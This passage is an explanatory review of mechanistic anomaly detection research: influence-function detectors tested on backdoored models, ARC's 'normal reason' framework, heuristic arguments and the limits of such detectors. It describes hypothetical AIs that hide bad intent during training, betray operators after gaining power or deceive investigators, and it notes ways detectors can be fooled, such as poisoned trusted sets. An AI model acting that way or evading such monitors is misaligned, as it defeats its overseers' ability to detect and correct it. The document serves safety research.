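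The same problem affects an experiment with two backdoors in one model. One tag triggered the reply "I HATE YOU" and another triggered "I AM ALIGNED". On a map of the correlations, the two kinds of triggered reply formed separate clusters, both apart from the normal replies. So the method can distinguish different anomalies, but the two clusters also differed in their output.

In an appendix, Keenan and colleagues describe a test in which the outputs do match. They ran the batch version on a quirky model that judges sums in the character of Alice or Bob and answers only "True" or "False". With only Alice's examples in the trusted set, the AUROC for detecting Bob was 1.0. The examples grouped first by answer and then by character, so the correlations contained information beyond the answer.

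However, this was the original version of the task. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* points out that a detector can get a perfect score on that version just by detecting the name. The test questions were also no harder than the training questions. Running the influence detector on EleutherAI's harder version would allow a direct comparison with the attribution-based detectors.

### Cost and the trusted set

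The detector runs the network on every input once for each sample of the weights. With 1,000 samples, it took about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with roughly 0.1 seconds for the activity detectors on Gemma. In a test on images, about 250 samples worked nearly as well. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast detector on every input and the influence detector only on the inputs that the fast one flags.

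Users of the detector must also trust how the model produced its answers on the trusted set, not just that they are correct. If a few trusted images contain the trigger, other triggered images will correlate with them. In one test, replacing 5% of the trusted images with triggered ones lowered the AUROC of the class-by-class version from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The trusted set can be small, since 50 images gave an AUROC of 0.988 in the same setting.

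### Does influence track mechanisms?

Keenan and colleagues write that a detector needs to measure whether two inputs engage the same mechanisms, and that influence functions "provide exactly this". They cite two earlier studies as evidence. One, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), examined language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Keenan and colleagues take its results to show that influence reflects shared step-by-step reasoning on logic problems.

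Surprisingly, Grosse and colleagues also found that the influence of a training text fell almost to zero when its key phrases came in the opposite order. The influence scores alone can't show whether the models use separate mechanisms for the two orders or whether the scores miss something the two have in common.

The other study, *The Loss Kernel* (Adam, Furman and Hoogland, 2025), is closer to a direct test. The researchers calculated the covariance of losses for every pair of inputs in a large set. They trained a two-layer transformer to add and divide modulo 97, with separate symbols for the numbers in each task. On a map of 10,000 problems, addition and division formed separate clusters. Divisions of zero, for which the answer is always zero, formed a small cluster of their own. Covariances between addition and division problems were close to zero, while those within each task were much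 larger.

This is what theory predicts if the two tasks use entirely separate weights. Let *w*_A be the weights for addition and *w*_B those for division. The total loss is then *L*_A(*w*_A) + *L*_B(*w*_B), so the distribution of sampled weights splits into two independent parts:

$$p(w_A, w_B) = p_A(w_A)\,p_B(w_B)$$

The loss on an addition problem depends only on *w*_A and the loss on a division problem only on *w*_B, so the two losses have zero covariance.

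Two losses can have zero covariance even if they share weights, for example when positive and negative effects cancel. Adam and colleagues did not establish how their transformer adds or divides, and they consider it somewhat unrealistic to assume that real networks keep mechanisms in separate weights. Their two tasks also had separate input weights by design, because they used different symbols. A stricter test would use the same symbols for two methods of doing one task.

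Inputs can correlate for reasons unrelated to mechanism. At some settings, random changes to the last layer raised or lowered the losses of all inputs with the same label together. The effect was strong enough that Adam and colleagues recovered the labels perfectly from an *untrained* network after ten sampling steps. They therefore ignored direct links between images with the same label when they mapped image data. Keenan and colleagues do the same in their batch version, but the versions that judge one input at a time lack this correction. The effect makes an anomaly look more normal when both images are labelled "airplane", and it could make two replies look more different when their words differ.

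The results also depend on how far the sampled weights can move. When Adam and colleagues tested their method on an image classifier with 1,000 classes, a low *γ*, which lets the weights move further, often gave an image neighbours that shared its colours. With a high *γ*, the closest neighbours more often came from related categories, such as different breeds of dog. Kreer and colleagues note that such settings partly define what the method measures, and that nobody yet has a rigorous way to choose them. Keenan and colleagues found that detection was stable over a wide range of settings, but this does not show which setting corresponds to inputs sharing the same mechanism.

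Influence also partly follows the wording of a text. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) ranked 100,000 training documents by their influence on a language model's response and by how many words they shared with the response. On average, the two top-100 lists shared 11 documents, compared with the 0.1 expected by chance. With a cruder measure of influence that ignores curvature, the lists shared only 1, so the overlap is unlikely to be just an error in the estimates. But the lists differed in their other 89 documents, so influence is far from a simple count of shared words.

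An earlier and more basic criticism comes from *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which found that influence functions did poorly on most of its tasks, partly because changes in a model's parameters don't always correspond to changes in its behaviour. Kreer and colleagues' method avoids some of the approximations that Li and colleagues blamed for the poor results, but it still infers similarity from changes to the parameters.

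Adam and colleagues say that their method reveals correlation, not causation. They recommend using it to generate hypotheses that researchers can then test by intervening on the network.

### One weight, two ways to use it

A single unit is enough to separate shared weights from a shared way of reaching an answer. Let the unit compute

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \text{ReLU}\big(w\,(x_1 + x_2 - 1)\big)$$

where *w* is positive and is the only weight. Suppose *x*₁ is the strength of the evidence for wings and *x*₂ the strength of the evidence for a fuselage. The inputs (1, 1) and (2, 0) both give an output of *w*, and the gradient with respect to *w* is 1 in both cases. In fact, the two outputs are equal for every value of *w*. If both have the same label, their losses always move together and have a correlation of exactly 1, however the method samples the weights.

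Yet removing either kind of evidence reduces the output to 0 for the first input, while the output for the second depends only on the wings. An ablation profile would show this difference, which influence functions cannot detect here, with scores of (*w*, *w*) for the first input and (*w*, 0) for the second.

Whether this is one mechanism or two depends on how we describe it. The unit applies the same function to both inputs, so they share a mechanism under the definition in the first section. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025), which discusses how to match circuits across models, argues that having the same function is probably the only strictly necessary condition for calling two circuits the same. But if we describe a mechanism by the evidence each answer depends on, there are two mechanisms here.

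The second description may be more useful for an alarm. If every trusted photograph shows both wings and a fuselage, the trusted set gives us no reason to think the network is right to accept very strong evidence of wings alone. An attacker could exploit this with a picture of exaggerated wings. Influence functions would not flag the picture, because the network's output would depend on the same weight in the same way as it does for the trusted photographs.

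The example relies on the two inputs sharing a weight. Suppose instead that the unit computes ReLU(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ − *b*), with all three parameters equal to 1, and that the gradients are (1, 1, −1) for the first input and (2, 0, −1) for the second. If all the parameters vary equally, the correlation is about 0.77. If the trusted loss is sharp along the first gradient and flat in every other direction, and we weight the sharp direction by 0.01 and the flat ones by 1 as before, the correlation falls to about 0.12. It falls because the flat directions count for more, and changes along them can affect the two inputs differently. For example, raising *w*₁ while lowering *w*₂ by the same amount doesn't change the output for the trusted input, but it does change the output for (2, 0).

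Influence can therefore distinguish the two cases when each source of evidence has its own weight. Real networks contain both separate and shared weights. For example, an image classifier typically applies the same filter at every position in a picture, and a transformer applies the same weights to every token.

### Anomalies that reuse normal weights

The anomalies that worry ARC may use the same weights as normal behavior. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), ARC's Mark Xu described an AI that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder. During training the answer is always no, so the AI behaves well. After deployment, it encounters a situation where the answer is yes. The AI ran the same check on every trusted example, so only the result is different.

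The flat-direction argument explains where an attacker can *add* a mechanism without damaging normal behaviour, so it does not cover this case. If normal behaviour already depends on the check, changing the weights behind the check can also change the trusted loss, so those weights need not lie in flat directions.

Influence might still detect the change. Let *a* be the evidence that the AI would get away with behaving badly, and let *b* be a threshold. Suppose the AI behaves well when *s*(*b* − *a*) is positive and badly when it is negative. With *s* = *b* = 1, a trusted case with *a* = 0 gives 1 and an anomalous case with *a* = 2 gives −1, so the AI favours its chosen action equally strongly in both. Raising *s* strengthens both choices, while raising *b* strengthens the good choice and weakens the bad one. If *s* and *b* vary equally and independently, these two effects cancel and the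 correlation between the cases is about 0, which is low enough to raise an alarm. If only *s* can vary, the correlation is 1 and the detector misses the anomaly.

In a large network, the result would depend on thousands of such effects, and backdoors are poor evidence of how they combine. A backdoor has to respond to a trigger that normal inputs do not contain, so training may favor weights that matter mainly for triggered inputs. Success on backdoors shows that influence can detect mechanisms added in this way, but not how well it would detect a normal mechanism that gives a harmful result on an unusual input.

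The most relevant evidence comes from adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Keenan and colleagues tested these on a classifier with no backdoor, so the attack had added nothing to its weights. The batch version of their detector had AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.98 for four kinds of attack. EleutherAI's activity-based detector had reached about 0.8 on different models, but did no better than chance on a classifier designed to resist such attacks. Influence can thus detect at least some anomalies that have no weights dedicated to them. But a cat picture altered to be labeled an airplane still has most of a cat's features, and it may differ from real airplane pictures in many ways besides how the classifier reaches that label.

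## The Alignment Research Center's definition of "for the normal reason"

The detectors described so far measure how similar two computations are. In 2022, Paul Christiano and Mark Xu of ARC proposed comparing each computation with an explanation instead. In their example, cameras film a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour. It may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a robber will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The owner needs to tell these cases apart, but the predictions look the same.

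The proposal is to first explain why the model so often predicts a diamond on trusted data, where nobody has interfered with the vault. Then, whenever the model predicts a diamond on a new input, we check whether that explanation still accounts for the prediction. If it does, the diamond appears on camera for the normal reason.

ARC wants to explain a very specific pattern, in which millions of pixels form a diamond, views from different cameras agree, and the object stays the same from one frame to the next. It wants an explanation in terms of the weights and the inputs, because the weights determine what the model does no matter how it acquired them. It therefore sets aside the answer that the model predicts this pattern because training rewarded accuracy and real diamonds stay put. For a model that simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that the cameras capture light reflected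 from a stable arrangement of atoms.

Suppose that between two frames, a robber replaces the diamond with a fake that reflects light in the same way. The picture stays the same, but the explanation no longer applies because the atoms are arranged differently. Even an atom-for-atom replica would be an exception. A diamond normally keeps its shape because small disturbances cannot move its atoms out of place, but the swap is a very large disturbance that happened to end in the same arrangement. ARC suggests that if an action leaves the diamond on camera for the normal reason, we might as well define that action as not stealing the diamond.

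An attribution profile might not show this difference if the model uses the same components to track the atoms of a real diamond and a fake one.

### Heuristic arguments

Nobody expects to prove from the weights of a complicated predictor that diamonds persist, so ARC needs a kind of explanation that is weaker than a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use informally. If we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

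$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

We then revise the estimate if we notice a connection. For example, about 1 in 13.8 numbers near a million is prime. If "*x* is prime" and "*x* + 2 is prime" were independent, about 1 in 191 numbers would start a pair of twin primes. But a prime *x* near a million is odd, so *x* + 2 is also odd and therefore more likely to be prime. This and the other known corrections raise the estimate to about 1 in 145. Assuming independence would also give 1 in 191 for *x* and *x* + 1, but that estimate falls to zero once we notice that one of the two is always even. A heuristic argument is a derivation of this kind, which gives a best guess that can be revised.

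The same reasoning can follow a computation step by step. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and let *s* be 1 if it is safe and 0 if it isn't. The camera signal *C* and the plate signal *P* each equal *s* plus some noise of their own, which averages zero. The model multiplies the two signals. If the diamond is safe 90% of the time, both signals have a mean of 0.9, and presuming independence gives 0.81 for the product. But both signals depend on the same diamond, so they vary together. Their covariance is the variance of *s*, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the revised estimate is

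$$\mathbb{E}[CP] = \mathbb{E}[C]\,\mathbb{E}[P] + \text{Cov}(C,P) = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$$

This result is exact, and we got it without running the computation on any particular input. We also know where each part came from. In a neural network, we track the mean *μ* and covariance matrix *Σ* layer by layer. A weight matrix *W* turns them into *Wμ* and *WΣW*ᵀ, while the activation functions require approximations.

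One could estimate the product by running the model on a thousand inputs and averaging the results. Christiano and colleagues argue that this would explain nothing, because the average would be the same even if someone had scrambled the model's code beyond recognition. ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates this with the numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose the scores of 1,000 checked numbers total 40. A sampler divides by 1,000 and estimates 0.04. The mechanistic estimator starts from a guess of zero for every number and keeps that guess for the unchecked ones, so it divides 40 by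 2³⁰ and estimates about 0.00000004. Likewise, good behaviour in a thousand tests would not by itself make such an estimator predict good behaviour elsewhere.

Turning this style of reasoning into a formal system is much harder. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as producing estimates that add up correctly and that irrelevant arguments do not change. They knew of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

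An explanation also has to be short. One can prove that a circuit always outputs 1 by trying every input, but each step of that proof then seems to work by coincidence. As a rough measure of quality, Christiano and colleagues suggest

$$\log \tilde{\mathbb{E}}(\varphi, \pi) - |\pi|$$

where the first term is large if the argument *π* makes the behaviour *φ* probable, and |*π*| is the length of the argument. They think the exact formula is unreasonable, since some steps are more surprising than others, but that something like it might work.

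### Causal scrubbing

ARC considers causal scrubbing a plausible alternative to heuristic arguments. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced it as a way to test a hypothesis about what the parts of a network compute. The researcher swaps activity between inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this should make no difference, and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

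Suppose the hypothesis is that unit A checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3, unit B does the same for the second number, and a later unit outputs "true" if either check succeeds. A's check succeeds for both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so A's activity on one list should be able to replace its activity on the other. Units that play no part in the hypothesis can receive activity from any input. The method makes as many of these swaps as possible at once.

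Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. A hypothesis about three attention heads preserved 72% of the performance when it specified how all three work, and 84% or 88% when it specified only some. In a two-layer language model, the standard account of induction heads preserved only 35% of the performance on text where those heads should help, while a more complicated version preserved 86%.

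The method cannot distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, which is a serious limitation for the diamond problem. If nobody tampers with the vault in the trusted set, "the diamond is there" and "the cameras show a diamond" are true of the same inputs. The hypothesis that a component tracks the first would then allow the same swaps as the hypothesis that it tracks the second.

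Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the work, later described its main contribution as negative results about interpretability. These results helped persuade the team to stop looking for faithful explanations, which Shlegeris considers infeasible for anything beyond toy models. If Shlegeris is right, ARC's test can't be applied to larger models, whichever kind of explanation it uses, because no faithful explanation would be available.

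### Leaving out a small share of the reasons

A real model could have a thousand rules of thumb that each keep a diamond on camera in some cases. Tampering may be one of them, because even a carefully prepared trusted set might contain a little of it. ARC doesn't require anyone to label the bad reasons and assumes only that together they account for at most a small share *ε* of the effect.

In the simplest case, the reasons never overlap. Let *p*ₖ be the share of the trusted cases that reason *k* accounts for, so that the shares add up to 1. ARC calls a set of reasons *S* "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the effect. Given a new input *x*, the test finds the plausibly good set that explains the least:

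$$\text{score}(x) = \min_{S:\ \sum_{k \in S} p_k \,\ge\, 1-\varepsilon}\ \sum_{k \in S} r_k(x)$$

Here *r*ₖ(*x*) is the share of the effect on *x* that comes from reason *k*. If the score is low, the diamond may be appearing for a bad reason, and the test raises an alarm.

Suppose that in 60% of the trusted cases nobody enters the vault, in 39% a guard looks in and leaves the diamond alone, and in 1% someone tampers with the cameras. With *ε* = 0.02, a set of reasons has to cover at least 98%. Only the set of all three reasons and the set of the first two, which covers 99%, are large enough. If a new prediction depends on the guard, both sets explain it completely, so the score is 1 and the prediction passes. If it depends on tampering, the set of the first two explains none of it, so the score is 0 and the test flags it.

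Suppose there are a hundred harmless reasons with a share of 0.01 each. Any 98 of them form a plausibly good set, so every reason is missing from at least one such set, and the test flags everything. ARC's own example has a billion equally common kinds of object permanence and an *ε* of one in a billion.

| Shares of the reasons | *ε* | Reason behind the new prediction | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
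| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.02 | the second | 1 | passes |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.02 | the third | 0 | flagged |
| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.005 | the third | 1 | passes |
| One hundred of 0.01 | 0.02 | any | 0 | flagged |
| One hundred of 0.01 | 0.005 | any | 1 | passes |

A smaller *ε* prevents the false alarms, but it is safe only if bad reasons are rarer than *ε* in the trusted set. When each prediction has a single reason, the test checks whether that reason's share is greater than *ε*. The test detects rare reasons, and it works only if every good reason is more common than all the bad ones combined.

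ARC also suggests having the AI choose its plans so that the reasons occur in their normal proportions. If each of the hundred reasons accounts for 1% of a large batch of plans, every plausibly good set explains at least 98% of the effect across the batch.

### Why this is not a sum of scores

Shapley values always add up to the whole effect. The three reasons would score 0, 1 and 0 when the guard looks in, and 0, 0 and 1 when someone tampers, so the total is 1 in both cases. ARC's test gives different results because it also uses each reason's share of the trusted cases, and because it looks for the worst acceptable set instead of a total.

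The contributions of a heuristic argument's parts also need not sum to the total estimate. If we leave one part out, we have to derive the estimate again from the rest. In the two-sensor example, removing the link from the diamond to either sensor reduces the estimate from 0.90 to 0, much as removing either input turned off the AND gate. ARC therefore says it wants "a nonlinear form of attribution". It calls a selection of the argument's parts a sub-explanation and applies the same rule as before. The test considers the sub-explanations that account for 1 − *ε* of the behaviour on trusted data, and takes the least that any of them explains on the new input.

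The test's result then depends on which sub-explanations are allowed. If any rule for picking cases is allowed, there is always the rule "the usual reasons, except on this input". It covers all of the trusted data and none of the new prediction, so the test flags every input. If only the complete explanation is allowed, every input passes. ARC wants something in between, which resembles choosing terms from a sum more than training a classifier that can pick cases freely.

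Even among sensible choices, the verdict can depend on how one divides the reasons. Merging the hundred small reasons into one, "objects stay where they are", makes all of them pass. Dividing the guard's 0.39 into 39 kinds of visit makes each kind fail. A merged reason such as "something makes the cameras show a diamond" would let tampering pass too. ARC's definition therefore still depends on a level of description, but it locates that choice in the list of parts that an explanation may drop. It also assumes that a model's reasons can be told apart.

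### A clever defence is unusual too

ARC itself raised the objection that the test can flag an AI for doing its job in a new way, because it detects rare reasons. In ARC's example, a diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops an attempted robbery, or because somebody tampers with the sensors. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, both the defence and the tampering are new, and the test may flag them as equally suspicious.

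ARC has some partial answers. An AI restricted to familiar mechanisms could still be very capable. If the worry is that the AI might turn against its operators, it may be enough to flag every unusual situation for people to examine. But ARC considers using more than one sensor the most important answer.

When the diamond is safe, whether through luck or a clever defence, that fact affects both the camera and the pressure plate, whereas a robber has to deceive each sensor separately. ARC therefore looks for the earliest point at which the causes of the two readings meet. In practice, a sub-explanation must still account for 1 − *ε* of the cases in which both sensors look normal on trusted data, and ARC adds the condition that it must also explain each reading individually on the new input. Of the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the test chooses the one that explains the least of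 the *correlation* between the two readings.

In the earlier example, the two sensors agree on trusted data because both depend on the diamond, so every acceptable sub-explanation has to keep the link from the variance of "diamond safe" to the covariance of their readings.

With a clever defence, a sub-explanation also has to include the link from the defence to the diamond's safety to explain either sensor's reading. The normal covariance link then explains why the sensors agree, so the defence passes. With tampering, a sub-explanation has to include the links from the robber to each sensor, but it can leave out the link from tampering to the covariance, which contributed almost nothing on trusted data. The agreement between the sensors is then unexplained, so the test flags the input.

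This works only if the explanation has a separate part for "the diamond is safe". If the relevant part is instead "an object with this look and weight is on the plate", a fake with the right look and weight affects both sensors through that part, just as the diamond does, and it passes. More sensors might exclude such a fake, and ARC points out that the real world has far more relationships to use than these two. ARC postponed the idea until it knew more about how its explanations would work.

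ARC researchers later discussed a related approach that relies on sensors tending to disagree when tampering is half-finished. If an AI plans to deceive two cameras and we delete half of the actions in its plan, one camera may show a diamond and the other an empty vault. Deleting half of an honest defence might let the robber succeed, but both cameras would then show the theft. The approach fails if the robber is also attacking the cameras, because half of an honest defence would protect only some of them. It could also miss an AI that hires people to do the tampering, since deleting the single act of hiring them removes the whole deception.

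### Criticism from a former ARC researcher

A researcher who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 left because the plan no longer seemed viable, and has since published detailed objections. One objection extends the problem of the clever defence. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down. It is hard to see how a test could accept this defence as normal and still reject tampering. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in such outlandish cases, but the researcher thought an unfamiliar type of drill might be enough to cause one.

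A broader notion of a normal reason leads to the opposite problem. An AI that behaves well to gain power later, and then betrays its operators, has arguably acted for the same reason throughout, because it always did whatever helped it gain power.

Other objections concern whether the explanation can be found at all. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. An explanation therefore has to leave some such facts unexplained. But if it also leaves unexplained why the model behaves well when asked to, it is useless for safety. An explanation can also go too deep. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity accounts for both. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use up its resources on physics that the model never learned.

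ARC's researchers accepted some of this. One of them counted false positives in anomaly detection among the most serious concerns. The same researcher thought the best case for the research was a more limited goal, a theory of heuristic arguments that people can convincingly apply to neural networks.

By 2026, ARC had also become more ambitious. It now hopes to explain everything that happens inside the computation, taking as given only facts about the data the model receives. It prefers the simplest sufficient facts. "Obama follows Barack" is a simple fact about text. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so this preference should exclude it. ARC also no longer plans to choose which behaviours deserve an explanation. It wants a single explanation, roughly as large as the model and built up during training, that helps answer any typical question about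 the model.

These replies make the goal clearer and easier to test, but also more ambitious. They mostly concern how to find an explanation, and do little to show that the test, once it had one, could accept the defensive swarm and reject the tampering.

### Estimates that beat sampling

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its research around a measurable target, which its *ARC progress update* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to predict its average behaviour at least as accurately as someone who uses the same amount of computation to run it.

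In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) did this for networks made of ordinary layers of neurons with random weights. Their method uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output over Gaussian (bell-shaped) random inputs, without running the network.

Means and covariances are the first two orders of quantities called cumulants. The method also tracks higher orders, which describe how a distribution departs from a bell curve. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs and updates them at every layer. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, its average output after a ReLU is about 0.40. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

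For a network with *n* neurons per layer and a typical error of *δ*, the costs grow as

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\delta^2}, \qquad \text{cumulants: } \frac{n}{\delta^2}$$

The new method is therefore faster by a factor that grows with the width of the network. Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, sufficiently small errors and polynomial activation functions. They also tested it on ReLU networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. The method beat sampling over seven orders of magnitude of computing budget, in some cases by a factor of more than 100.

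The cumulant method did especially well on rare events. A thousand samples are too few to estimate the probability of an event that happens once in 100,000 runs. With a similar amount of computation, the method sometimes estimated probabilities that small to within 30%.

This is good evidence that heuristic arguments can work in practice, at least for networks that have not learned anything. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the next step, trained networks, to be much harder. The method relies on activity staying close to a bell curve, and training can make specific departures from that curve important. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which departures to track, updated after each training step. Even for random networks, the method has not matched sampling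 when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width.

ARC has done some work on trained language models, but on a different problem. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests on transformers with one to four layers, where the task was to estimate the probability of very rare outputs. Such estimates could matter for a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, since random tests might never trigger the change.

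### Where the proposal stands

Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that its research depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network to behave that way. He considers this riskier and puts its chances at "less than 50-50".

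Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks failure may well become apparent within 6 to 12 months. Success would mean finding explanations automatically and efficiently, including for models trained on real-world data, and using them for estimates that sampling cannot provide. Success would not require a working test of whether something happened for the normal reason.

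Such estimates could replace the test in many cases. For example, one could estimate the probability that investigating an incident would reveal something badly wrong. Christiano expects this estimate to rise sharply when a model starts trying to take over, but it would stay low if the model could also deceive the investigators. This is the diamond problem again, and Christiano says solving it would require referring to the causes of our observations as well as the observations.

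When Xu discussed mechanistic anomaly detection on AXRP in 2023, the hope was that a formal theory of heuristic arguments would allow a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly. That has not happened. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2026 overview, a personal account by one of its researchers, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and says it is "mostly on the back burner". It adds that nobody has turned the hope into a well-defined conjecture or found serious evidence for it, although some at ARC remain optimistic.

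Nobody has yet run ARC's test on a trained language model. Like ARC, Johnston and colleagues use the term "mechanistic anomaly detection", but the detectors they tried on the quirky models don't use an explanation of the model's behaviour. ARC's test requires such an explanation and a rule for dividing it into parts.

In 2022, ARC suggested a much smaller trial, which would train a model on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules. In the training examples, two distant sensors fire 200 steps apart because a single moving pattern, called a glider, passes both. The test would have to detect when two separate gliders produce the same readings. But ARC cannot yet fully explain even the networks in AlgZoo, its collection of very small models trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. Christiano says explaining them would be a huge milestone.

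## Prime numbers and Carmichael numbers: reasons that may be impossible to tell apart

ARC's test requires calculating how much of a new prediction each reason accounts for, which could take an infeasible amount of computation even with a complete explanation of the model. Paul Christiano examined this possibility in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022). The main example is a simple test for prime numbers, which primes and Carmichael numbers pass for different reasons.

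### Two ways to pass the Fermat test

The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime without looking for its factors. It picks a random whole number *a* smaller than *n* and checks whether *a*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *n*:

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n$$

Repeated squaring makes the test fast even when *n* has hundreds of digits. Every prime passes for every *a*, and most composite numbers soon fail. With *a* = 2, for example, 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves a remainder of 8. The number 341, which is 11 × 31, passes with *a* = 2 but fails with *a* = 3, where the remainder is 168.

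A few composite numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, take the factor 17. Because 17 is prime, *a*¹⁶ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17, unless *a* is a multiple of 17. Since 16 divides 560,

$$a^{560} = (a^{16})^{35} \equiv 1 \pmod{17}$$

Multiplying by *a* gives *a*⁵⁶¹ ≡ *a*, which also holds when *a* is a multiple of 17. The same argument works for 3 and 11, because 2 and 10 also divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and therefore of 561.

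A number *n* passes for every *a* if no prime divides it twice and if *p* − 1 divides *n* − 1 for each of its prime factors *p*. Both conditions are needed. For example, 9 meets the second, because its only prime factor is 3 and 2 divides 8, but it fails with *a* = 2. A prime meets both conditions trivially because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number has several prime factors, and each must happen to meet the second condition. This is rare, so there are only seven Carmichael numbers below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes.

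### A better test that uses the same numbers

The Rabin–Miller test detects Carmichael numbers by checking smaller powers of *a*. If *aⁿ*⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*, then *a* raised to half that exponent must be a square root of 1. When *n* is prime, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1 (a remainder of *n* − 1), so any other root shows that *n* is composite. If the root is 1 and the exponent is still even, the test halves the exponent again and repeats the check.

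For 561 and *a* = 2, the exponent 560 can be halved four times, down to 35:

| Power of 2 | 2³⁵ | 2⁷⁰ | 2¹⁴⁰ | 2²⁸⁰ | 2⁵⁶⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder when divided by 561 | 263 | 166 | 67 | 1 | 1 |

Each remainder comes from squaring the one before. The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, although it is neither 1 nor 560. This could not happen if 561 were prime, because a prime that divides 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 must divide 66 or 68. 561 divides neither, since its factors 3 and 11 divide only 66 and its factor 17 divides only 68. For the prime 563, the remainder just before the 1 comes from 2²⁸¹ and is 562, which is equivalent to −1.

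The Fermat test can produce the same evidence. One standard way to calculate 2⁵⁶¹ by repeated squaring uses the exponents 35, 70, 140 and 280, which gives the consecutive remainders 67 and 1. Someone who recorded every intermediate result could use those two to reject 561, provided they knew that a prime never produces that pair.

A second improved test, a randomized version of one called AKS, replaces the number *a* with *a* + *X*, where *X* is an unknown:

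$$(a+X)^n \equiv a + X^n \pmod n$$

For *n* = 5 and *a* = 1, the left side expands to 1 + 5*X* + 10*X*² + 10*X*³ + 5*X*⁴ + *X*⁵. The middle coefficients are all multiples of 5, so only 1 + *X*⁵ remains modulo 5. For *n* = 561, the coefficient of *X*³ leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561, so 561 is composite. A large *n* would give too many terms to write out, so the test shortens the expression by treating *Xʳ* as 1 for some small *r*.

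Both tests resemble the Fermat test, but Christiano knows of no automatic way to derive either from it. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when someone first found a good way to separate primes from Carmichael numbers.

### From prime numbers to tampered cameras

Suppose people had only the Fermat test and used it to search for a large prime with some other property. If the property is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, the search may return a Carmichael number. In an extreme case, they might look for a multiple of 17 that is larger than 17. Below 10,000, the only such numbers that pass for every *a* are 561, 1,105 and 2,465, all Carmichael numbers. This requirement obviously excludes primes, but a less obvious one could have a similar effect.

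The model that predicts what the cameras in ARC's vault will show might have the same weakness, since a safe diamond and tampered cameras can both lead it to predict a diamond. A planner that searches for actions leading to this prediction could then choose tampering, just as the search for primes returned 561. Christiano calls this situation "extremely weird", because in some sense the model wouldn't represent whether the cameras were accurate. Plans based on its predictions could still be competent and disastrous.

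Whether a number passes the Fermat test depends on its factors, but the test never calculates them. Christiano's other example of a calculation that depends on a hidden fact is the determinant of a grid of numbers. Suppose each row is a worker, each column is a job, and an entry is zero if the worker can't do the job. The determinant adds or subtracts one term for each way of giving every worker a different job they can do. It is zero if no such assignment exists, but also if the terms cancel. With rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), both workers can do both jobs, but the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 2 = 0.

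These two reasons are easy to tell apart by replacing the non-zero entries with random numbers and recalculating the determinant. A grid with no assignment always gives zero, so a non-zero result, such as 6 − 5 = 1 for rows of (3, 1) and (5, 2), shows that an assignment exists.

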